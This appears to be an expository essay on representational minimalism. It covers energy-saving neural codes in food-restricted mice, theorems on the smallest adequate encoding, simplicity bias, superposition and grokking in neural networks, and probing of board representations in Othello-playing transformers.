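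### How scarce energy is

In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) restricted the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks, until the mice had lost 15% of their weight. The researchers then recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while the mice watched natural scenes and moving stripes. The mice ate their fill before each recording, so the results reflect weeks of scarcity rather than immediate hunger.

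In underfed mice, the excitatory currents that neurons received from one another were 29% smaller than in well-fed mice, so reversing them took 29% less energy. The neurons still fired just as often, because their resting voltage was closer to the firing threshold and a given current changed their voltage more. These two changes also amplified random fluctuations, so weak inputs were more likely to make a neuron fire. Many neurons in this part of the cortex fire most for stripes at a particular angle, and in the underfed mice they responded to a 32% wider range of angles.

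The underfed mice lost fine visual distinctions but kept coarse ones. A program that decoded the mice's neural activity could distinguish outdoor scenes from scenes of the home cage equally well in both groups, but it distinguished similar scenes less well when using activity from the underfed mice. Padamsey and colleagues also trained mice to escape from water by swimming toward stripes at a particular angle. When the other stripes differed from that angle by 10 degrees, underfed and well-fed mice did equally well. At 7.5 degrees, the underfed mice did worse. At 5 degrees, which both groups found hard, the difference between them was not statistically clear.

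This should happen when each bit takes more energy, since the distinctions that matter least per bit are the first to stop being worth encoding. The change was not simply caused by a lack of fuel. The underfed mice had lower levels of leptin, a hormone released by fat cells, and when Padamsey and colleagues restored those levels for ten days, the neurons' tuning returned to normal. *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission* describes a model in which a cortical area short of energy can likewise adapt by weakening its synapses, although the model concerns stimulus intensity rather than angle.

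Two animals that have lost the same share of their weight may not save energy equally. In *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with females and compared them with the earlier males. In males, energy use in the visual cortex had fallen by 24% and the neurons' selectivity for angle by 27%. In females, these fell by 12% and 13%, and neither change was statistically significant. Leptin had fallen by 72% in males but only 28% in females. The study could not rule out a smaller version of the same response in females.

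Scarcity should reduce some kinds of precision more than others. It makes both energy and meals more valuable, so the value of the energy used to encode a bit may hardly change relative to the value of a meal. Distinctions that help an animal find food should then survive, while those that serve other purposes should become coarser. The starving flies described earlier, which could still form memories of food, fit this pattern. The question is open for mice, because Padamsey and colleagues did not test images related to food. They note that hunger may sharpen how mice represent such images.

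### Does selection favour accurate perception?

An animal that keeps only the distinctions its tasks require might have a badly distorted picture of the world. Donald Hoffman and colleagues argued in 2015 that natural selection generally produces such distortion. As Dalla Riva recounts, their Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem compares perception tuned to payoffs with perception that tracks the true state of the world. When both have the same limited number of perceptual states, perception tuned to payoffs usually wins. Hoffman likens what we see to the icons on a computer desktop, which are useful but do not resemble what goes on inside the machine.

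For example, suppose a fish lives among pools with four levels of salt, all equally common. It thrives at levels 2 and 3 and sickens at levels 1 and 4, and it has only two percepts. An accurate fish uses one percept for the fresher pools (1 and 2) and the other for the saltier pools (3 and 4). Each group contains one good level and one bad one, so the percepts don't help it choose a pool. A fish tuned to payoffs uses one percept for 2 and 3 and the other for 1 and 4, and always chooses well. Both codes carry one bit, so the accurate fish encodes just as much information but gets no benefit from it.

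Anderson replied in 2015 that animals also have to correct their own condition. A fish in a bad pool needs to know whether to swim toward fresher or saltier water, but it has the same "bad" percept at both extremes. It therefore needs three percepts (too fresh, about right and too salty), which carry 1.5 bits. This code preserves the order of the salt levels, though it still merges levels 2 and 3.

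*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) extended the reply to animals with many goals. A primate uses the same eyes to find fruit, avoid predators, choose mates and navigate. If it cannot retune its vision for each goal, a code that keeps only what helps it find fruit may merge things the primate must distinguish when a predator is near. In simulations with several tasks and a fixed perceptual system, the fittest organisms perceived the world accurately. Hoffman and Singh had considered multiple tasks in 2012 and saw no reason why they should make perception more accurate, but left the question open pending a detailed mathematical model.

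*Between Interface and Truth* models a world with a finite number of states and an animal with one fixed encoding that gives each state a percept. Each task assigns a number to every state, and the animal has to estimate that number from the percept alone. For any two states, let σ² be the squared difference between their numbers, averaged over all tasks. Dalla Riva proves that the animal can estimate without error if and only if σ² = 0 for every pair of states that share a percept.

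Giving two states a percept of their own to share, instead of one each, adds an average squared error of

π₁π₂σ² ÷ (π₁ + π₂)

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the two states. If each state has a probability of 0.1 and every task gives them numbers that differ by 1, merging them adds 0.05. If only one task in a hundred distinguishes them, by the same amount, merging them adds 0.0005. Selection against the merger is then a hundred times weaker, and may be too weak to matter.

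New tasks can add to the distinctions an adequate encoding must keep, but they never remove any. How many they add depends on which states differ in payoff, not simply on the number of tasks. A single task requires the encoding to separate every state if each has even a slightly different payoff. Adding a thousand more tasks requires no new distinctions if states with equal payoffs in the first task also have equal payoffs in the rest. If an animal has fewer percepts than the groups of states its tasks distinguish, it must merge some states whose payoffs differ.

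Dalla Riva also simulated populations of 500 agents over 5,000 generations, in a world with 11 states and 11 available percepts. When the tasks distinguished every pair of states well, about 65% of the agents ended up with a separate percept for every state, compared with 0.014% of randomly chosen encodings. About 15% did so in a second set of tasks, which distinguished some pairs less well, and close to 0% did in four other sets.

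The population that represented its world most accurately also made the largest errors on average. Mutation kept producing agents that merged two states, and in that population's tasks every merger hurt performance substantially. In the other populations, agents merged states whose differences barely mattered for their tasks, and performed almost as well. Near-perfect performance therefore does not show that a system represents every state of its world.

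These proofs reconcile Hoffman's result with that of Berke and colleagues, since both follow from the same calculation applied to different tasks. The proofs show when the number and grouping of percepts must follow the world, but they leave open Hoffman's claim that percepts need not resemble it. Performance in the model depends only on which states share a percept, so swapping one percept for another doesn't change it. Four arbitrary icons for the four levels of salt would serve the fish as well as four sensations of increasing saltiness.

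The argument against Hoffman also depends on perception staying the same across tasks. Padamsey and colleagues cite earlier work in which hunger changed how the cortex represented food-related images, so vision is not completely fixed. If an animal could retune its senses for every goal, each goal would have its own most efficient code, and Hoffman's argument would apply to each code separately.

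### The smallest adequate encoding in symbols

The multi-task proofs limit the number of percepts but do not assign each one an encoding cost, so an animal with percepts to spare can keep useless distinctions. In *Task Ecologies*, Dalla Riva's minimum-complexity theorem about next-word prediction does compare adequate encodings by cost.

Let W be a finite set of world states, each with a probability π(w) greater than zero. Let P_w(· | c) be the probabilities of the possible next words after context c when the world is in state w. Two states are equivalent, written w₁ ~ w₂, if P_w₁(· | c) = P_w₂(· | c) for almost every context c in training. An encoding p gives each state a code p(w). If the system makes the best possible use of the codes, its average prediction loss is

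L\*(p) = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, p(W))

where Y is the next word and C is the context. The first term is the uncertainty about the next word that would remain even if the system knew the exact state. The second is the information about the next word that the system loses because its codes merge states. It is zero if and only if every pair of merged states is equivalent.

The theorem says that, among encodings with no such loss, the minimum complexity is

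H(W/~) = −Σ π(K) log₂ π(K)

where the sum runs over the groups K of equivalent states, and π(K) is the total probability of the states in a group. Only the encoding that gives each group exactly one code reaches this minimum. The proof is short. An encoding without loss cannot merge states from different groups, so it either matches the groups or divides them further, and dividing a group always adds entropy. With actions in place of words, the same formula gives the figures in the table for the animal that meets eight kinds of object.

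The theorem assumes that one encoding serves every context. This holds for a language model with fixed weights, but not for one that gets new weights for each task. Examples in a prompt only affect which of its existing distinctions the model uses. The theorem also assumes that the system uses its codes perfectly and makes no avoidable errors, and that entropy is the only encoding cost.

Dalla Riva relaxes the ban on errors by adding a penalty of β per bit, so the best encoding minimises L\*(p) + βH(p(W)). It should keep two groups of states, A and B, separate only if this improves prediction by more than βh(λ) on average, where λ is A's share of their combined probability and h(λ) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities λ and 1 − λ.

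For example, suppose that A and B lead to the same predictions in 49 contexts out of 50, and that in the remaining one the next word shows for certain which group the state belongs to. The average improvement is then h(λ)/50, so the distinction is worth keeping only if β is less than 0.02. This threshold depends on how often the training text reveals the difference, and it is the same whether A is common or rare because λ affects the benefit and the encoding cost equally.

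### What the language-model experiments test

In one test of these ideas, Dalla Riva trained very small language models to predict the next character of code written in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. The training text mixed ordinary code with the same code stripped of its brackets, and had no labels showing whether brackets matched. Dalla Riva then measured how much better the models predicted correctly bracketed code than code with its brackets shuffled.

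Models that had never seen brackets in training showed no difference (a score of −0.002), which is unsurprising because they had nothing from which to learn about brackets. The score rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the training text had brackets, and to 0.78 when all of it did. The 0.46 result is more informative, because a tenth of the exposure produced more than half of the effect.

In another experiment, models trained on English, French and German made larger errors on Italian and Finnish, and still larger ones on the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an unknown script. The models also disagreed more with one another as the text became less familiar. This fits the theory, which implies that training does not determine how a model treats differences that never mattered in training. But almost any theory of learning would predict larger errors on unfamiliar languages, so the result is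 weak evidence for this one.

Both experiments measured the models' predictions, not their internal states. They support the claim that the training ecology affects which distinctions a model makes, but they don't show that a model drops the distinctions it doesn't need, which is what representational minimalism adds. Dalla Riva checked the rule for when to merge groups against exact calculations based on real texts. The rule matched at every step for Dante's *Commedia* and at all but one for the *Communist Manifesto*, but those calculations found the best encodings directly, without training a model.

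### Can a relative cost be tested?

If encoding costs depend on the ecology, a defender of the principle could explain away any counterexample by assuming an undiscovered task. Suppose the animal that only eats turns out to distinguish light food from dark food. The principle predicts the eat-or-ignore code, which does not make this distinction, so the prediction appears to be wrong. The defender can answer that the animal must have some task for which shade matters, and that its code has the lowest encoding cost for that ecology.

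To prevent this, the investigator should describe the ecology before inferring the content, using evidence independent of the representation. For an animal, she can watch what it does in the wild, count how often it meets each kind of object and estimate how much its mistakes harm it. For a network, she can examine the training data and the objective. She then works out the cheapest adequate code and, before testing the system, writes down which things it should fail to distinguish.

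Suppose a researcher has seen an animal eat small moving objects and flee large moving ones, and has seen no other behavior that depends on an object's properties. She predicts a 1.5-bit code that ignores shade, and ignores size when an object is still. To test this, she could show the animal a light, still object until it loses interest, then replace it with a dark one. If the animal's interest returns, her prediction was wrong, and either her description of the ecology or the principle is wrong.

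The defender may still propose a task that depends on shade, but now needs evidence that the animal performs it, for instance from filming the animal as it changes colour. The proposed task should also yield new predictions. If the animal matches the shade of everything it rests beside, it should distinguish light predators from dark ones but still confuse large still objects with small ones. If shade matters only for food, it should also confuse light predators with dark ones, and the smallest adequate code carries 1.75 bits instead of 2.5. Further tests could refute either version. A task proposed only to fit a result gains no support from that result, as with the behavioural rules that sceptics devised after each chimpanzee experiment.

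The ranking of contents therefore depends on the environment, but it is not a matter of opinion. Once the investigator has specified the tasks, their frequencies and the costs, she can calculate the cheapest adequate code, though she can be wrong about whether the system uses it.

The relevant ecology is the one that shaped the system, and it is often hard to describe independently of the system because it may no longer exist. The caves that blind cavefish first entered, for example, may be gone. If biologists reconstruct an ancestor's tasks from the anatomy of its brain, they cannot then use those tasks to show what the brain represents.

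Engineers have better records of how they trained a network, but those records do not fully determine the cheapest representation. The minimum-complexity theorem starts from a list of world states that somebody has to choose. If the list leaves out shade, the theorem does not apply to shade. In a large language model, nobody can check every context, so Dalla Riva accepts that researchers can only estimate which states the model treats alike. Later training on other tasks can also add distinctions that training on the original text hardly rewarded, so an investigator who examined only that text would predict too coarse a code.

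## Does training favour cheap representations in neural networks?

Training by stochastic gradient descent has no direct counterpart to the energy an animal uses on a representation. It measures a network's errors on a batch of examples as a single number, the loss, and slightly changes every weight (the strength of a connection between two units) in the direction that reduces the loss. The loss does not include the energy the computer uses. In most networks, the hardware also does the same multiplications for every input whether a unit is active or silent, so a network takes no longer to answer when it represents something it doesn't need.

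The analogy with natural selection therefore works only if something else makes some representations harder for training to find or keep. The size of the weights, the width of the layers, the number of layers, and the speed of learning can all do this. Dalla Riva's theorem does not show whether these pressures are strong enough to produce the smallest adequate encoding.

### What takes the place of energy

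Many engineers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step of training. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.1%, a weight that does nothing to reduce errors loses half its size in about 700 steps. Weight decay can therefore remove useless representations that would persist under natural selection. In a population of a few thousand fish, for example, chance can outweigh the tiny benefit of losing one useless visual distinction.

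However, weight decay is an odd measure of encoding cost. The usual penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A signal that reaches the next layer through one weight of 10 adds 100 to this sum. Ten copies of the signal, each with a weight of 1, have the same effect on the next layer but add only 10. The penalty therefore favours redundancy, unless the copies need large weights of their own.

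Width is the number of units in a layer. Features in a layer share these units, so adding one feature can make the others less accurate. The number of layers limits how many steps a network can run in sequence. A network with 12 layers cannot multiply by doing up to 99 successive additions, so it needs a method that does more at once, such as a table of products. A language model that writes out its working gets more steps, but its computation is then no longer fixed.

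Speed of learning matters because gradient descent responds to the remaining errors. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) notes that a language model can often predict the same word from a familiar phrase, the grammar or the topic. Once the model has learned one of these clues, the loss falls, which reduces the pressure to learn the others.

### Most random weights give simple functions

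Even before training, a network is much more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The reasoning is similar for computer programs typed at random. A random string of bits starts with a particular 10-bit program once in 1,024 attempts and with a particular 20-bit program about once in a million, so the outputs of short programs turn up more often. The argument requires several conditions, and Valle-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that one of them is poorly understood.

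*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this bias explains why large networks do well on inputs they have not seen. The networks had ten layers of 40 units and took seven binary inputs. They answered yes or no to each of the 128 input combinations, so there were about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. The researchers drew 100 million sets of random weights and measured the complexity of each resulting function by how well its list of 128 answers could be compressed.

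With ordinary starting weights, each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability. But each extra bit also doubles the number of functions, so the networks were about equally likely to produce any level of complexity. When Mingard and colleagues drew the starting weights from a wider range, the bias towards simple functions weakened. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but this was not enough to offset the greater number of complex ones.

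The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks with the weaker bias made significantly more errors when the correct function was simple. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training examples, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than guessing. When the correct function was very complex, both kinds did badly. Earlier studies had found the same bias but usually could not vary it, so they could not rule out some other property of the networks as the cause.

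A preprint of the same work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports that the results of training can also be predicted from random weights. The researchers multiplied the probability that random weights produce a function of a given complexity by the probability that a function of that complexity fits the training examples. For example, a function that is wrong on 20% of inputs has a probability of about 0.8⁶⁴, less than one in a million, of fitting 64 random examples. The results closely matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks computed. Networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs were too large for this calculation, but they too made more errors when the starting weights came from a wider range.

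In evolutionary terms, this bias affects which variants arise rather than which survive. We can use low encoding cost to infer what a system represents only if a representation with a low encoding cost was available to it, and the bias makes that more likely for networks. The bias does not show that training penalises representations with a high encoding cost.

The bias also concerns a network's outputs, not its internal states. It could favour "obstacle ahead" over a map if the two would make a robot behave differently in some situation. It doesn't help researchers choose between two mechanisms that produce the same output for every input.

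### When a complex feature is worth learning

A bias towards simplicity can lead a network to use the wrong feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) describes networks that ignored a complex feature even though using it would have made them more robust. Similarly, a network that sorts photographs into land birds and water birds may learn to detect water, because most of the water birds in its training data were on water. It will then misclassify a duck on grass.

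According to Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, which feature a network uses depends on how much data it has. They propose that training approximately minimises

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe a model p, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct the model's predictions. The description is a single cost, but better predictions help with every example.

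Suppose a model that detects water takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 bits of correction per photograph, while a model that detects the bird's shape takes 1,100 bits and needs 0.1 bits per photograph. The shape model has the lower total once there are more than 2,500 photographs (1,000 ÷ 0.4). A third model recognises each photographer's habits, takes 11,100 bits and needs no correction. It has the lowest total above 100,000 photographs, and a network that minimised the total would then fail on photographs by anyone new.

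Marty and colleagues found both kinds of switch in networks trained to classify handwritten digits as above or below 5. In some experiments, the digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue. The networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. In others, each image had one of many watermarks, which together gave a better clue than shape but took more data to learn. With enough examples, the networks switched from shape to watermarks. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden change.

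To estimate L(p), the researchers trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and added up the extra errors, in bits, that the networks made before learning it. A feature therefore counts as simple if this kind of network can learn it from few examples. This is the right way to measure how simple a feature is in a system's own primitives, but it makes the high correlation less surprising, because the features a network learns quickly on their own are also the ones it uses first when several are available.

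### Easy features dominate a network's activity

A network may represent an easy feature much more strongly than a hard one that it uses just as well. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report two properties of a list of binary inputs. One was easy because a weighted sum of the inputs determined it, and the other was hard because it depended on combinations of inputs. The network learned to report both perfectly, even for new lists. But in the last layer before the answers, the easy property explained over 50% of the variation in activity and the hard one only about 5%.

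One cause is that networks learn easy features first, and whatever they learn first tends to take up more of their activity. Training a network on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another is that a network can compute a hard property in several ways. For example, it can work out whether exactly one of A and B is true by detecting "A without B" and "B without A", or by detecting "at least one" and "both". If a network mixes several methods, no single pattern of activity accounts for much of the variation.

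The same bias appeared in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and generally persisted with weight decay. The bias means that easy features account for more of a network's activity, but it doesn't show that training removes hard ones. An investigator who ranked features by how much activity they explain might miss one that the network needs for half its task. Comparing whole networks can be just as misleading, because a network trained on both properties looked much like one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard one.

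### Five features in two dimensions

Limited width might seem to force a network to drop its least useful features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that it can instead pack several features into the same units. In their opening example, a network has to pass the values of five features through a layer with only two dimensions and then reconstruct them:

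x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the five values and x̂ is the reconstruction. The matrix W gives each feature a direction in the two-dimensional layer, b is a set of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes each active feature as having a random value between 0 and 1. Errors in more important features add more to the loss.

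When all five features are active most of the time, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network drops only the least important one and arranges the other four in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each is absent 90% of the time, it keeps all five and arranges them like the corners of a pentagon.

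Pairing works because the two features are rarely active together. When only one is active, the other's reading is negative, and ReLU sets it to zero. When both are active, they partly or completely cancel, but if each is active 20% of the time, this happens in only 4% of cases. If the features become half as common, the benefit of representing the second one falls by about half, but the two are active together only a quarter as often. Sharing a dimension therefore becomes more worthwhile as features become rarer.

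In a pentagon, an active feature with a value of 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, because cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The readings for the other two features are negative, so ReLU removes them. The network can use the bias b to reduce the false readings, but it still makes more errors than if every feature had its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and it is the drawback of representing more features than there are dimensions.

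The example supports one part of representational minimalism. When width is scarce, the importance and frequency of features determine which ones a network keeps, much as they determined which distinctions were worth encoding for an animal. But a network with a narrow layer may still represent many things, because the number of directions that fit in a layer grows exponentially with its width if small overlaps are acceptable. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. Researchers have since developed tools called sparse autoencoders to separate features packed into overlapping directions.

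### Why memorising becomes more expensive

Grokking is a delayed switch from memorising to generalising. In a typical experiment, a network has to add two numbers modulo 97, which is like adding hours on a 97-hour clock. Researchers train the network on some of the 97² = 9,409 possible pairs and test it on the rest. It soon gets every training pair right but does badly on the others. After a long period with no apparent progress, it starts to get the others right too.

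Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the switch to a difference in cost. They propose that the network contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms, that both give the right answers for the training pairs. One memorises the pairs and the other uses a general rule. Training minimises

prediction loss + α × ½‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights, and α is the strength of weight decay. Even when every answer is right, training can reduce the prediction loss further by giving the right answers higher scores, which usually takes larger weights. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. Training gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the other.

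Networks learn the memorising circuit faster, so it dominates at first. But this circuit has to store every training example, so it needs larger weights to produce the same scores as the data grow. The general rule already gives the right answer for each new example, so it doesn't need larger weights.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that memorising adds 2 to the squared norm for each example, while the rule adds 1,000 regardless of the number of examples. Memorising then adds less than the rule with 100 examples (200) and more with 5,000 (10,000). The two methods add the same amount at 500 examples, which Varma and colleagues would call the critical dataset size. The network should keep memorising well below this size and eventually switch to the rule above it.

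Varma and colleagues confirmed two surprising predictions of the theory. If a network that has learned the rule continues training on far fewer examples than the critical number, it goes back to memorising and does badly on the test pairs. This "ungrokking" is strong evidence for the theory because the researchers only removed examples. Near the critical number, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, a network can end up with a mixture of both. In one such case, test accuracy rose late in training but only to 83%.

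Grokking is the closest parallel in neural networks to selection for low encoding cost. Memorising the examples and using a rule work equally well on the training task, but a steady pressure replaces whichever has the higher encoding cost. An investigator therefore needs to know how long training lasted, because halfway through, the network still relies on memorising, even if the rule would take less to encode.

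### Does grokking depend on smaller weights?

Later experiments mostly support a link between grokking and the size of the weights. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) measured the weight norm in 14 runs with a delay between memorising and generalising, and found that it was lower when the network generalised than when it had memorised in every run. Networks whose weights shrank faster also generalised sooner, but the norm when they memorised did not predict when they would generalise. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width generalised at a similar average weight size. With too much weight decay, networks could not even memorise the training data.

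These are correlations, so the shrinking weights might accompany the switch without causing it. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) tests this by rescaling the weights after every training step to keep the norm at a chosen level, and concludes that the norm controls how long the delay lasts.

*When Data Falls Short* (2025), however, reports networks that grokked without weight decay while their norm rose continuously, and concludes that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is necessary for grokking. This is good evidence that weight decay is not the only cause, but weaker evidence against the idea that the general rule is more efficient. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same scores with a smaller weight norm. Without weight decay, training keeps raising the scores, so the norm can rise even while the network switches to the more efficient circuit.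 But then something other than weight decay must favour that circuit, and Varma and colleagues' explanation does not identify it.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The strongest evidence that training does not always find economical representations comes from networks that generate images. Picbreeder was a website where people bred images, each produced by a small network that computed a pixel's colour from its position. Visitors chose the parents of the next generation from 15 images at a time, and the site mutated the parents' networks, sometimes adding units or connections.

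Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, took a Picbreeder network that draws a skull and converted it into a standard layered form without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layers to draw the same skull, using gradient descent from random weights. The two pictures look identical. Each picture shows a network's output at every pixel, so the researchers could compare the networks' complete behaviour, which would be impossible for a language model.

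The two networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and the network uses only 24 distinct activity patterns. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make an eye wink. The trained network has many more patterns, most of which look nothing like a skull, and the picture becomes symmetrical only in the final layer. Changing any of its weights distorts the skull. Kumar and colleagues call its representation fractured, because separate mechanisms produce the two sides, and entangled, because those mechanisms interfere with each other.

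The order might have been hidden, since a network can encode a feature in a combination of units. Kumar and colleagues therefore examined combinations of units and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered.

The trained network represents the two sides of the skull separately, although one shared representation would have been almost enough. This counts against the claim that gradient descent generally finds the representation with the fewest parts. It's less clear that training failed to minimise resource use, because the network had room for both sides and extra patterns did not increase its computation.

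The two networks also had different tasks. The trained network only had to match one finished picture. Visitors to Picbreeder chose among mutated offspring over many generations, so a network had more descendants if its mutations produced interesting pictures instead of noise. Encoding symmetry once gives a network this advantage, because a mutation changes both sides together. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull. An investigator who first described the ecology of each network, as representational minimalism requires, would have had a reason to expect shared parts only in the evolved one.

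Evolution alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's algorithm to evolve networks towards fixed target pictures without human selection. These networks had more units and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues also point out that the shortest description of a skull need not have a separate control for its jaw. The orderly network may therefore be better for making new pictures without being the most compact way to draw the skull.

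These small networks show that identical behaviour can come from very different representations, and that gradient descent can produce the untidy kind, but not how often this happens. The main text analyses one picture, a skull, and an appendix adds two more. People had bred all three pictures for their appearance. Each trained network was trained on every pixel of a single picture, so it never had to generalise. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on many skulls to see whether it would eventually learn that skulls are symmetrical.

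Follow-up work suggests that the result depends on the details of training. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find orderly solutions, but only in networks with the right depth and number of connections. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with AI models that can interpret images. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but its parts did not correspond neatly to features such as the mouth or eyes. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that orderly networks also retain more of what they have learned when trained on something new. This would help only a network that has to keep learning.

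### What is known about larger models

Language models learn some simple patterns first. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews studies in which models' early predictions follow each word's overall frequency, and in which a part of the network that predicts each word from the previous one develops early in training. It also offers another explanation, that networks learn common patterns first and simple patterns happen to be common in the data. Lampinen and colleagues' experiments suggest that simplicity and frequency both matter, since making a feature more common also made it more dominant.

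If networks learn simple patterns first, a feature's structure is a clue to whether a model represents it, but if they learn common patterns first, an investigator should count how often the feature occurs in the training data. *Data Distribution as a Lever* proposes changing these frequencies by repeating or rephrasing difficult examples, so that a language model learns easy and hard features at a more even pace.

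Large models also rarely learn a task from scratch. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data makes complex features easier to learn, because the network has already learned much of what they require. A feature that would take a million examples to learn from random weights might then take a few hundred. Similarly, the robot that already has a map needs to add little to avoid walls. Ranking features by how hard they are for small networks to learn from scratch may therefore give the wrong order for a large pretrained model.

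The evidence for fractured representations in language models is mostly behavioural. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add up small numbers of pencils, pens and erasers, and it was right all three times. When they used the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, it was wrong all three times. They conclude that GPT-3 had separate mechanisms for adding different kinds of object, but it could have had a single mechanism that received less accurate numbers when the objects were animals.

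GPT-4, a later model, adds both correctly. It may have replaced several mechanisms with one, as in grokking, or it may still have separate mechanisms that now all work. Kumar and colleagues accept that its answers cannot show which, because they would be correct in either case.

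## What has the principle got right and wrong about particular networks?

A network's answers aren't enough to establish what it represents, so researchers also train probes, small models that predict a specified property from the network's activations. Researchers can then change the activations and see whether the answers change. Networks trained on a board game are the clearest case because researchers know the exact board position after every move.

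### Whose disc is it?

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no rules or description of the board, and the network had to predict the next square. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. This rate rose to just 0.02% when the researchers removed a quarter of all possible games from training, so the network had not simply memorised games.

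The network might have learned a long list of associations between moves, or it might represent the board. If it represents the board, it could record each square either as black, white or empty, or as "mine", "yours" or empty, where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move.

The two board codes carry the same information as long as nobody has had to pass, because the number of discs on the board shows whose turn it is, but they require different computations. With "mine" and "yours", one rule covers every move: an empty square is legal if a line of "yours" leads from it to a "mine". The network has to predict both players' moves, so with "black" and "white" it needs one version of the rule for each player, or an extra step that converts the colours first. Representational minimalism therefore favours "mine" and "yours".

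That ranking depends on the type of network. Someone who kept the relative labels on paper would have to relabel every disc after every move, whereas with colours they would change only the trapped discs. A transformer avoids this work because it computes its representation afresh from the list of moves instead of updating a stored board.

Li and colleagues probed for black and white. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. A two-layer probe misclassified only 1.7%, so they concluded that the representation was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then probed the same network for "mine" and "yours" in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023).

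| Probe | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 75.0% |
| Two-layer, black or white | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine or yours | 99.6% |

In a relative code, a black disc is "mine" or "yours" depending on whose turn it is, so no single weighted sum of that code can identify black discs throughout a game. The two-layer probe could compute the colour by combining "mine" with whose turn it was, so its high accuracy came partly from its own computation.

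The principle favours the right code here, but only in hindsight. Li and colleagues started with the description that a human player would use. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* attributes the relative code to the model playing both sides, and the later paper calls the code sensible "in hindsight", given the symmetry of the game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) likewise argues that determining which moves are legal requires only distinguishing one's own pieces from the opponent's. That is close to an argument from encoding cost, but none of these researchers estimated the cost of either code.

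### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the board their probe decoded from them had one disc flipped. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that were legal on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors per case, counting both missed and illegal moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked even on boards that no legal game can produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

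Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one.

These interventions are strong evidence that the network uses a representation of the board, but they can't alone show which of the two codes it uses. At any given move, turning a black disc white also turns "mine" into "yours" or the reverse, so Li and colleagues' intervention worked even though they used the less natural black/white description. The better evidence for the relative code is that one fixed direction per square identifies "mine" on both players' turns. Nanda and colleagues also found some components that attend only to the moves of the player about to move and others that attend only to the opponent's.

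In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the board layout. The finding is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network.

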